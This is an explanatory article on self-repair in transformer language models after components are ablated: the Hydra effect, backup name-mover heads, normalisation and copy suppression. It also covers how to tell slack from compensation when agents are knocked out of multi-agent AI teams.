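# Self-repair after ablation (the Hydra effect) and how to read recovery after agent knockouts in multi-agent AI systems

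## What does it mean to remove a component, and how is recovery measured?

Self-repair occurs when researchers disable part of a large language model while it is running and later parts of the network change what they contribute, restoring much of the lost output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) named one form of it after the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off. When one layer was disabled, a later layer of the same kind became more important.

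Self-repair complicates one of the main ways to learn what a component does, which is to remove it and see whether the output suffers. Often the output hardly changes, even when the component matters. For example, GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three components of the network help to write that name, but Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that disabling all three changes the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. Rushing and Nanda (2024) argue in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that such results make removal an unreliable guide to what a component does.

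The effect of removing a component is also hard to interpret in teams of AI agents. *ORCH* (2026) describes a system in which three language models analyse a question separately and a further step merges their analyses into one answer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the full team scored 0.733, and with one model removed it scored 0.700. We can't conclude that the other two made up for the loss, or even that the group was maintaining a goal, without knowing what replaced the missing model and what the output would have been if everything else had carried on unchanged.

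### From tokens to logits

Given the text so far, a language model computes a score called a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Each logit by which one token leads another multiplies the odds in its favor by about 2.7. When "Mary" leads "John" by 2.57 logits, the odds are about 13 to 1. If the lead shrinks by 0.28, they are still about 10 to 1.

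The networks in question are transformers, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe in detail. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. A layer contains two kinds of machinery:

- Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head gives a weight to each earlier position, gathers information from those with high weights and brings it to the current one. The three components in the "Mary" example are attention heads, and they copy the name from the start of the sentence to its end.
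- The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward block) works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of small units called neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small.

Every attention head and every MLP adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and later layers take their input from that sum. At the last layer, the stream is therefore the starting vector plus everything the components have added.

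Two steps turn this sum into logits. A final normalisation (LayerNorm in some models, the simpler RMSNorm in others) divides the stream by a factor S, which grows with the stream's overall size. The model then compares the result with a stored vector w for each token in the vocabulary. If C₁ to Cₙ are the outputs of the components, the logit of a token is, leaving aside some learned constants:

logit = (w · C₁ + w · C₂ + … + w · Cₙ) / S

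Each term w · C / S is one component's own contribution to that token's score, which can be positive or negative. We can therefore measure from a single run how much each head directly raised or lowered the score of "Mary".

In the formula, S depends on the whole stream, so removing one component changes S and rescales the contributions of all the others, even though their outputs are unchanged. McGrath and colleagues, like Rushing and Nanda, keep S at its value from the intact run when they calculate contributions.

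A second catch, which the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out, is that the stream is a sum only of outputs that the layers have already produced. Each layer computed its output from the stream it received, through steps that are far from additive. If layer 5 adds something different, layer 6 gets a different input and changes its own output, and so on through the last layer. Subtracting a head's term from the formula therefore gives the right answer only if nothing after that head changes.

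### What goes in the missing part's place

Ablation means replacing the output of a network component with another value during a run, to see what changes. The word suggests cutting something out, but a transformer has no blank value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes, so the experimenter has to put something there. Three substitutes are common:

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros.
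- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over many inputs.
- Resample ablation puts in the output that the same component produced on some other input, for instance a prompt drawn at random from the training data.

Zero is probably the least natural of the three replacement values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary, since nothing in training makes zero a neutral state for a component. A head may add much the same vector on every input, and later layers may depend on it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into this steady average and the part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Resampling keeps the value realistic but adds noise, because the result depends on which other prompt supplied the value. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for that reason.

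Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which the substitute for a removed component does damage. It deletes information that later layers needed, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a head carries the name "Mary" and the experimenter swaps in its output from a sentence about Tom. The later layers lose "Mary" and also receive "Tom". To separate these effects, Li and Janson searched for the constant value that least damages the model's predictions. On the task with the two names in GPT-2 small, this constant did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation for the median component, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. The best constant carries no more information about the sentence than the other substitutes do, so they attribute all the extra damage to spoofing. On this one task in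 one small model, most of the harm attributed to losing a component came from the substitute.

The choice of substitute matters even more when experimenters remove many components at once. *Through the Looking Glass* first replaced only the components that its method had identified as necessary for a prediction, and the three substitutes agreed to within seven percentage points. When it instead kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. Zeros did better because they also wiped out the parts of the network that had been suppressing the answer, which has nothing to do with the components under study. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) goes further and treats all three methods as uncalibrated doses of a single continuous intervention.

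### Direct effect, total effect and the gap between them

A component can influence the answer by two routes. Its output goes straight into the final sum, and it also changes the input of every later component that draws on the stream. The direct effect covers only the first route: it is the change in the output caused by the component's own contribution, with all other components held at their original values. The total effect is the change when the component is altered and everything downstream is free to change as well. McGrath and colleagues take both definitions from the theory of causal inference. Write Y for the logit, Z for the component, z for its normal output, z′ for the substitute and M for all the other components. Then:

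total effect = Y(Z = z′) − Y(Z = z)

direct effect = Y(Z = z′, M held at its original values) − Y(Z = z)

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. The direct effect is the difference between the terms for z′ and z in the logit formula. Researchers also use "direct effect" to mean the size of a component's term in the intact run. In this sense, a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit has a direct effect of 0.5.

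One would expect an ablation to do at least as much harm as the direct effect predicts, because it takes away the component's own push and may also starve later components of input they need. McGrath and colleagues found the opposite for most prompts and layers of the model they studied. Rushing and Nanda turned the discrepancy into a measure:

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

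Their example is a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. They ablate it by resampling. The substitute comes from unrelated text and has almost no direct effect on this token, so the head's direct effect changes by about −0.5. If nothing downstream changed, the logit would fall by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means downstream changes offset three fifths of the expected loss.

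For the same head, other outcomes would read as follows.

| Change in logit | Self-repair | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No net change downstream |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the right token scores higher without the head |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Later components do worse as well |

Rushing and Nanda call the case in the bottom row downstream breakage and do not count it as a kind of self-repair.

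This measure of self-repair is a net figure, so different events can produce the same value. The result is 0.3 if a later head starts adding 0.3, if a later head stops subtracting 0.3, or if the normalisation factor S shifts by an amount worth 0.3 while every head and MLP behaves as before. The measure also works poorly for heads that mainly prepare information for later heads, because they have little direct effect to compare. When self-repair is expressed as a share of the direct effect, dividing by a number close to zero gives extreme percentages. For each head, Rushing and Nanda therefore concentrate on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect is largest.

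Even a clean measurement can leave a head's importance unclear. If a head has a large direct effect but ablating it changes nothing, its total effect is zero whether the head is irrelevant or important and fully compensated for.

### Removing an agent

A multi-agent AI system consists of several agents that exchange messages and share a task. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and often its own tools. One may plan, another write code and a third check the result. An agent knockout removes, silences or replaces one of the agents. Papers on agent teams usually call this an ablation too, but it is less confusing to keep that word for components of a neural network.

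As with ablation, what an agent knockout measures depends on what replaces the removed agent. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a system that analyses public datasets, with separate agents for clarifying the question, finding data, analysing it and writing the report. Its knockouts remove one of these agents at a time and leave the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, to do the missing work. The resulting score is for a team with a stand-in for its specialist, and it may be much higher than the score of a team in which no agent does that work.

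A team's output may stay good after a knockout for two broad reasons. The team may have had slack, meaning enough spare capacity to keep the output good without any remaining part changing its behaviour. Or the remaining parts may have compensated, meaning they changed their behaviour in a way that offset the removal.

A majority vote shows how well slack alone can preserve a team's accuracy. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three agents are, which happens 83.7% of the time. If two agents are removed, the majority of the remaining three is right when all three are (34.3%) or exactly two are (44.1%), for a total of 78.4%. The team loses 40% of its members but only about 5 percentage points of accuracy, even though the remaining agents don't adapt and need not know that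 the others are gone.

The same team would show compensation if each of the remaining three agents worked more carefully and raised its accuracy from 70% to about 74.4%, which would bring the vote back to 83.7%. The compensation is then about 5 points, the difference between that score and the 78.4% the three would have reached without changing. This applies the logic of the self-repair formula to a team, comparing the actual result with the result if everyone else had stayed the same. Comparing the score with zero, or with a single agent's accuracy, would overstate the recovery because most of the difference would be slack.

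The amount of slack depends on the team, and in this example it comes largely from the agents' mistakes being independent. If the five agents made the same mistakes, the vote would be right 70% of the time with five members, three or one, and losing two would not lower accuracy. Some members make a team perform worse. *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026) reports that removing the quantitative agent from a team of trading agents raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, by between 0.2 and 0.48 in the fine-grained version of the system. The other agents need not have compensated for the removal, since taking away a harmful contribution could produce such an improvement by itself.

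Networks have slack as well, particularly when the measure is coarse. "Mary" has a lead of 2.57 logits, so it could lose half a logit with no repair and still be the model's first choice. An experimenter who recorded only the chosen word would see no change and might mistake this for recovery, which is a good reason to measure logits.

*ORCH* lacks the corresponding baseline for its three-model team. Accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points when one model was removed, and the paper takes this moderate drop as support for real cooperation among the agents. The two remaining models may have behaved exactly as before, or the merging step may have used their analyses differently once the third was gone. To tell these apart, we would need to know what the team would have scored with the two models' original analyses and an unchanged merging step.

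## What happens when attention heads or layers are removed from a language model?

With a language model, researchers can get the baseline that the three-model team lacked. They record each component's contribution in an intact run, ablate one component, and record all the contributions again to see which later components changed and by how much. The main experiments of this kind date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are old and small by current standards. They still supply much of the evidence on self-repair, and in 2026 researchers began testing how well the results carry over to other models.

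### Name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found self-repair by accident in *Interpretability in the Wild*, while trying to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. To answer "Mary", the model has to pick the name that appears only once. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Over 100,000 sentences with random names, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

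GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of these 144 heads a role in the task. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and others pass this information on. Three heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Two others also attend to names but lower the names' scores.

To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. This average kept the information that a name belonged at the end of the sentence, but not which name. The right name's lead fell by 5%, though it should have collapsed if the three heads were the only source of that name.

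Wang and colleagues then searched again for heads with a large direct effect and found some that had not stood out before. They named the top eight backup name movers. In the intact model, only four of these closely resemble the name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two mostly copy "John", the wrong answer, so the eight are evidently not all spare copies of a name mover.

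When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers, the lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. The eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 logits in the intact model to 1.68 after the ablation. If it had stayed at 0.57 and everything else had been the same, the lead would have dropped to about 1.2. The backups' contribution rose gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers, while the contribution of randomly chosen heads stayed flat.

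To test whether the backups actually preserve the answer, rather than just contribute more, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run. The lead shrank by a further 0.57 logits, which confirms that the backups' response matters. This is only about half of the 1.11 logits the backups had added, so other components probably made up for part of the frozen response.

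The word "backup" can also mislead, because these heads are also active in the intact model. Their 0.57 logits are more than a fifth of the original lead. Rushing and Nanda point out that on more varied text, some of the backups move names even without ablation. The label describes how the heads behave on one kind of sentence, and they may have a different role on others.

### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

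Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes self-repair. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step, so that the network learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues could test this because their 32-layer model, Chinchilla 7B, was trained without dropout.

They gave the model 1,209 factual statements from the Counterfact dataset, each with its ending removed. One example is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For each prompt, they ablated all the attention heads in one layer at once by resampling from 15 other prompts. They tracked the logit of the token the intact model had ranked first.

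In their main example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads of layer 18. Layer 20 then contributed much more to the favoured token, while the other attention layers barely changed. Several MLPs that had lowered the token's logit in the intact run now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues describe layer 20 as taking over the function of layer 18, and call this the Hydra effect. Ahmad and colleagues dispute that such changes are a response to the loss, arguing that the coupling behind them already exists in the intact model.

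McGrath and colleagues repeated the measurement for every layer and every prompt. They compared the total change in the direct effects of all later layers with the direct effect of the ablated layer. When they ablated a middle layer, the later layers restored about 70% of the loss. If such a layer contributes 1 logit to the favoured token, ablating it lowers that token's logit by only about 0.3.

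The relation was tightest at layer 23, where direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. The more layer 23 had contributed on a given prompt, the more the later layers offset its removal. The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss was restored. Restoration was incomplete. At every layer after the thirteenth, an extra logit of direct effect came with less than an extra logit of compensation.

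The source of the compensation also changes with the depth of the ablated layer. After ablations in earlier layers, later attention layers provide a considerable part of the compensation. After ablation of layer 23, almost all of it comes from MLPs that suppress the token less. Layer 23 therefore shows very little of the Hydra effect in the strict sense, in which another attention layer becomes more important, even though compensation is most regular there.

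Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect, though it may have encouraged it in GPT-2 small. It is unclear why the effect exists, since nobody switches off layers when a model is in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks a component by chance, which would favour networks that can cope with the damage, but they did not test this.

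### Single heads on ordinary text

Neither experiment settled how common self-repair is. One used a single type of sentence, and the other removed entire layers, a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated attention heads one at a time on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For Pythia-1B, they measured each head over a million tokens of The Pile, the mixed collection of documents the model was trained on.

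For many heads in the later layers, removing the head lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect would predict. So self-repair is not limited to names or facts, or to the removal of whole layers. It also appeared for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Pythia models run each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after these heads, and it must account for the repair.

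However, self-repair was rarely complete, and it varied widely between heads. Rushing and Nanda reject simple summaries such as "late heads get 70% of their effect back" because their data contradict them. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues report for Chinchilla 7B is an average over factual prompts at some of its layers, and there is no reason to expect the same figure elsewhere.

The variation between individual tokens was just as large. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of several heads in Pythia-410M. Two of these heads showed self-repair on average, but individual tokens varied widely around that average. Across their data, self-repair was sometimes far smaller than the head's direct effect and sometimes far larger, in which case the model did better after the ablation.

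For two other heads, the head's contribution to a token had no clear relation to what the token lost when the head was removed, even though one of the two often had a substantial direct effect. Rushing and Nanda take this as a sign that later changes may offset nearly everything some heads contribute.

### Larger and newer models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the same sentences with two names to test whether larger models recover as well as small ones. Their main comparison covers six Pythia models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All six learned from the same data in the same order, so size is the main difference between them.

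In each model, Gupta and colleagues ranked the heads that retrieve the right name and set the top ones to zero until they had removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They matched the models on lost contribution rather than on the number of heads removed, because ten heads contribute different amounts in different models. They then measured how much the right name's lead over the wrong one changed on 2,000 new sentences. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the share of the lost contribution that came back.

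| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed (logits) | Change in the lead (logits) | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | +0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | +0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | +0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | −0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | −0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | −0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models recovered all of the loss and slightly more. In the three larger ones, over half of the loss reached the output. Part of the difference comes from heads that lower the score of the right name. These heads lower it less in the larger models, so weakening that effect recovers less of the loss.

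The larger models still have backups. When Gupta and colleagues froze the heads that had responded most in the 12B model, the lead fell by another 0.30 logits. But it took 34 heads to account for 90% of the positive response in that model, compared with one in the 1B model. The changes across all the remaining attention heads, positive and negative, added up to only 0.07 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads' changes may cancel out others', but they leave this for future work.

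They found the same trend in OPT, another family of models, but the evidence comes from one simple task and from zero ablation, the least natural of the usual ablation methods. Size also can't be the only factor, since Chinchilla 7B restored about 70% of the loss at its middle layers, more than twice the share that Pythia 6.9B restored, although the two experiments differ in both task and method. Extending the trend to today's leading models would be risky because they are far larger than any of these.

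Self-repair also occurs when a component is only damaged. Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. Gupta and colleagues quantized ten name-retrieving heads in Pythia 410M with deliberately poor settings. The heads kept working but contributed 1.70 logits less, while the right name's lead fell by only 0.54. Self-repair therefore has some practical relevance, since a model that looks unharmed by quantization may have lost much of what particular heads contribute.

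In more recent open models, later layers offset earlier ones even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), a layer typically reverses part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

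Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of a layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction to match. If a layer contributes less, the next layer has less to reverse, so part of the loss should disappear without any backup compensating for it. This can't explain self-repair in general, since they found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model family in which Wang and colleagues first observed the backups. It does suggest that in many newer models an ablation disturbs an ongoing balance between layers.

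### Where self-repair is weak or absent

Early layers show little self-repair. In Chinchilla 7B, ablating an early attention layer changed the output a lot, although these layers have almost no direct effect on it. They mainly prepare information for later layers, which do worse when it is missing. The measure of self-repair also works poorly for such components. The last few layers have large direct effects, but few components come after them that could change in response.

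Some kinds of attention head may also lack backups. Rushing and Nanda report, from anecdotal evidence only, that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. A previous-token head carries information about each token to the next position. An induction head uses this information to continue repeated patterns. For example, if "Mary" followed "Aunt" earlier in a text, the induction head raises the score of "Mary" when "Aunt" appears again. Rushing and Nanda suggest that models may need these operations on nearly every text and so dedicate particular heads to them.

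Results from Gong and colleagues complicate that suggestion. They studied induction in eight models outside the GPT-2 family with conditional co-ablation, their method for finding heads that matter more once others are removed. In all eight, the induction heads that the method selected filled a gap in an incomplete circuit better than the same number of random heads did. Some induction heads can apparently stand in for others, at least in part. The comparison doesn't measure how much of the output these heads would restore after an ordinary ablation, so Rushing and Nanda's observation may still hold for the typical induction head.

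The contrast between early and later layers also appears in transformers that don't process language. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) examines six tabular foundation models. These models take a table of example cases with known answers and predict the answers for new cases, such as whether a customer will repay a loan.

Rezaei Balef and colleagues skipped one layer at a time, which amounts to a zero ablation of everything the layer adds. A good final prediction could mean either that later layers had recovered from the loss or that the skipped layer had never mattered. To see what happened between the skipped layer and the final prediction, they trained a separate decoder for each layer to turn its output into a prediction. This let them track prediction quality from layer to layer, averaged over a range of classification tasks.

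Skipping a middle or later layer generally made the predictions worse just after the gap, but they then improved again, most clearly in TabPFN(v2). The predictions did not recover when the first layer was skipped. Losing an early layer harmed the predictions of TabICL and LimiX-2M less than those of the other models. Both process the table more thoroughly before it reaches the layers that were tested, which probably leaves less for the early ones to do.

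Rezaei Balef and colleagues call this recovery self-repair, but their evidence is weaker than that from language models. They scored the predictions by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. This score hardly changes once a model separates the two groups well. Later layers could therefore bring it back up by doing what they always do, in which case the recovery would be slack. Showing compensation would require comparing each later layer's contribution with and without the skip.

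In another experiment, Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained a small tabular model with a single layer that runs up to six times in a row. It performed almost as well as a model with six different layers. This makes slack a serious possibility. If the layers of a full-sized model also repeat much the same refinement, removing one may reduce performance only slightly, even when none of the others compensates.

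## What restores the output inside the network?

Self-repair is a single number, but it can have several sources. Rushing and Nanda split it up by adding together the changes in the direct effects of all later attention heads, then doing the same for all later MLPs. Whatever these two sums leave unexplained comes from the final normalisation:

self-repair = change in later heads + change in later MLPs + effect of normalisation

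Gupta and colleagues use a similar split, but they separate the heads that push the right answer down from all other components. In GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2 small, these suppressing heads reduce the right name's lead by 0.41 logits in the intact model. Ablating ten name-retrieving heads led to 0.97 logits of self-repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and changes in other components for 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalisation.

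### Normalisation

Normalisation can restore part of the output even if no head or MLP changes what it does. The model divides the residual stream by a factor S before computing logits. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, which lowers S to S′, and dividing by this smaller number scales up everything that remains in the stream.

Rushing and Nanda work out the size of this effect for a head with nothing after it except the final normalisation. Before the ablation, the token's logit is w · r / S, where r is the residual stream and w is the stored vector for the token. The ablation changes r by the difference between the head's old and new outputs, and it changes the divisor to S′. Subtracting the old logit from the new one gives:

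change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

The first term is the boost to the token's existing logit, measured relative to the average token. The second is the loss of the head's own contribution, which the new divisor also enlarges slightly.

Suppose a token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Normalisation has repaired 0.19 logits, although no other component's output has changed.

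If the token had started with a logit of 2, the same ablation would have produced only 0.03 logits of repair. Normalisation amplifies whatever prediction is left without restoring the information that the head supplied, so it helps most when the rest of the network already gives the token a high logit.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream shrinks because components often write in similar directions. Removing a head's output shortens the stream if that output points the same way as the rest of it. Substituting an output from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length, because the substitute probably won't point that way. The stream should shrink more on tokens where the head has a large direct effect, because other components are probably promoting the same token.

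Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. S fell on about 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting it. Only the final normalisation comes after this head, so normalisation alone must have more than made up for the loss. They picked both heads because they illustrate the effect well, so we can't infer its typical size from these results.

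### How much of the repair comes from normalisation?

Published estimates of normalisation's role seem to conflict, but they are percentages of different things.

| Source | Intervention | Result | What the percentage refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample ablation of single heads on ordinary text | Normalisation accounts for around 30% | The ablated head's direct effect |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Shifting one or two important neurons in a true-or-false task | Normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% | The response of individual later units, such as neurons |
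| Gong and colleagues | Ablating the three name movers in GPT-2 small | Backups keep about 80% with normalisation fixed | The growth in the backups' importance |

To get their 30%, Rushing and Nanda divided normalisation's repair on each token by the head's direct effect, limited each result to between 0 and 100%, and averaged over the tokens where the head mattered most. They sometimes describe this average as a share of self-repair, but it is a share of the direct effect. If a head's direct effect is 1 logit, total self-repair is 0.5 logits and normalisation supplies 0.3 of those logits, then normalisation offsets 30% of the direct effect but supplies 60% of the repair.

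The cap at 100% also makes the average hard to interpret. An average of 30% could mean that normalisation offsets 30% of the direct effect on every token, or all of it on three tokens in ten and none on the rest. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that normalisation matters, not as a precise measurement.

Ahmad and colleagues studied models that judge whether a statement is true or false. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that carry more than half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons toward their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer. This replaces one normal value with another, so it needn't shrink the stream the way deleting an output often does.

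They also measured how individual later units responded, not how much of the output was restored. Normalisation could restore a good part of the output even if it explains little of the change in a particular neuron's contribution.

Gong and colleagues measured how much more damage ablating a backup head does once the name movers are gone. When they repeated the measurement with the normalisation factors fixed at their values from the intact run, the backups kept about 80% of the increase, while the average increase for other heads fell below zero. Rescaling by normalisation had therefore inflated the apparent importance of many heads, and removing it made the backups easier to identify. These figures measure the importance of the backups, so the missing 20% is not normalisation's share of the repaired output.

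The GPT-2 XL experiment comes closer to measuring normalisation's share of the repair itself. Normalisation supplied 0.14 of the 0.97 logits, or about 14%. But that experiment measured the lead of one name over another, and normalisation enlarges a lead in proportion to its size. With S/S′ at 1.02, a lead of 2.57 logits grows by 0.05, while a lead of 10 grows by 0.2. Normalisation should therefore look less important in tests that compare two plausible answers than in those that compare the right answer with an average token.

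### Erasure and anti-erasure

The rest of self-repair comes from later components that change their outputs, sometimes only by suppressing the answer less. In erasure, a later component partly cancels an earlier one's output. Ablating the earlier component removes this cancellation, an effect called anti-erasure.

Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds x to a token's logit and a later one that responds by adding −0.7x. If x is 1, they add 0.3 together. Ablating the early component leaves the later one with nothing to cancel, so its contribution can go to zero. The logit then falls by only 0.3, although the early component's direct effect was 1. The difference of 0.7 is counted as self-repair, even though no component has started adding to the token's logit.

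This works only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If both instead respond to a third component further upstream, ablating the first would leave the −0.7 in place, and the logit would fall by the full 1. Rushing and Nanda therefore use the term "erasure" only when there is a causal link between the two components.

McGrath and colleagues had observed erasure by whole MLPs in Chinchilla 7B. Rushing and Nanda looked for it in individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M and selected the tokens where that MLP repaired the most. For each of these tokens, they found the neuron that contributed most to the repair.

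On many of these tokens, the neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP as a whole often raised the same logit strongly, so measuring only the whole MLP would have hidden the erasure by some of its neurons.

A few neurons can do much of the repair. The last MLP of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but for one ablated head, the top neuron made up at least 10% of the direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons that do the repair change from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons erase different kinds of prediction.

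However, selecting the neurons that helped most can exaggerate their importance. When thousands of neurons change slightly, some will help and others will hurt, so the contributions of the top few can add up to more than the total repair. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 60% of the neurons in the last layer barely change, while many small changes among the remaining 40% cancel out.

Some of the neurons that repair the most don't erase in the intact model. In Llama-7B, only the top repairing neuron typically had a negative effect on the correct token. Anti-erasure therefore accounts for some, but not all, of the repair in MLPs.

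### Copy suppression

It may seem wasteful for a network to write something and then cancel it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a case in which the cancelling is useful. They studied an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating words too readily. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they may predict "love" again.
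2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, such as "war", more likely.

McDougall and colleagues first looked for this behaviour in the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For about 85% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

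They then ablated everything the head does except copy suppression. Copy suppression alone accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions over a large collection of web text. It is therefore the head's main function, and it isn't limited to sentences about Mary and John.

In those sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared. This activates the layer-10 head and a similar one in layer 11, the same two heads that Wang and colleagues had found lowering the scores of names. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the two heads attend to her name less and lower its score less.

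To find out how much this contributes to self-repair, McDougall and colleagues compared each later component's contribution to the right name's lead before and after ablating the name movers. The two copy-suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total change. Released suppression accounted for a similar share in GPT-2 XL (0.32 of 0.97 logits, or 33%), although only the GPT-2 XL total includes normalisation.

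Released suppression can restore only as much as the suppressing heads had been removing, unless those heads begin to support the answer. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten retrieval heads already released 0.32 of the 0.41 logits of suppression. When Gupta and colleagues ablated twenty or more, the other components supplied at least twice as much repair as released suppression did.

Copy-suppressing heads can also compensate for each other's loss. If researchers ablate the layer-10 head, the prediction it would have suppressed reaches layer 11 more strongly, and the head there often suppresses it more. Self-repair can therefore keep a token's score down as well as up. It moves the output back towards the intact model's output, whether or not that output is right.

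### How backup heads take over

Backup name movers also help restore "Mary", but by copying the name. In the intact model, the name movers' output makes these backup heads attend less to the names. When the name movers are ablated, the backups attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit. The copy-suppressing heads attend less to "Mary" and so lower its logit less. Both changes raise the logit of "Mary" relative to "John".

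McDougall and colleagues tested what the backups respond to. The backups might respond to the prediction of "Mary", which the name movers write into the residual stream along that token's stored vector. The researchers took the changes in the outputs of the name movers and the layer-10 suppressing head after an ablation and split them into a part along the "Mary" vector and a part at right angles to it. They then fed each part separately into the attention of later heads.

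For most backup heads, leaving out the part along the "Mary" vector made little difference. The signal that holds these heads back must therefore lie mostly in the other part, but McDougall and colleagues could not identify it.

An experiment by Rushing and Nanda points to the same kind of signal. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers receive, bypassing the layers in between, the backups began to copy names. The information that a name is needed must therefore be present before the name movers act, and something written afterwards must keep the backups from responding to it. The name movers' own output is a likely source, since ablating them also activates the backups.

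The backups don't respond to just any damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the effect of ablation on the output. When they ablated these sets instead of the name movers, their method for finding backups ranked the known backups no better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.40, where chance is 0.5. Ablating the name movers gave an AUC of about 0.94.

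### Correction by the next layer

Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers oppose each other in many newer models. Unlike copy suppression, which involves particular heads, this opposition involves whole layers and occurs on nearly every token. Training produces the pattern. It was missing from OLMo 7B after 5% of training, began to appear by 21% and grew stronger after that. Most of the opposition comes from the MLPs.

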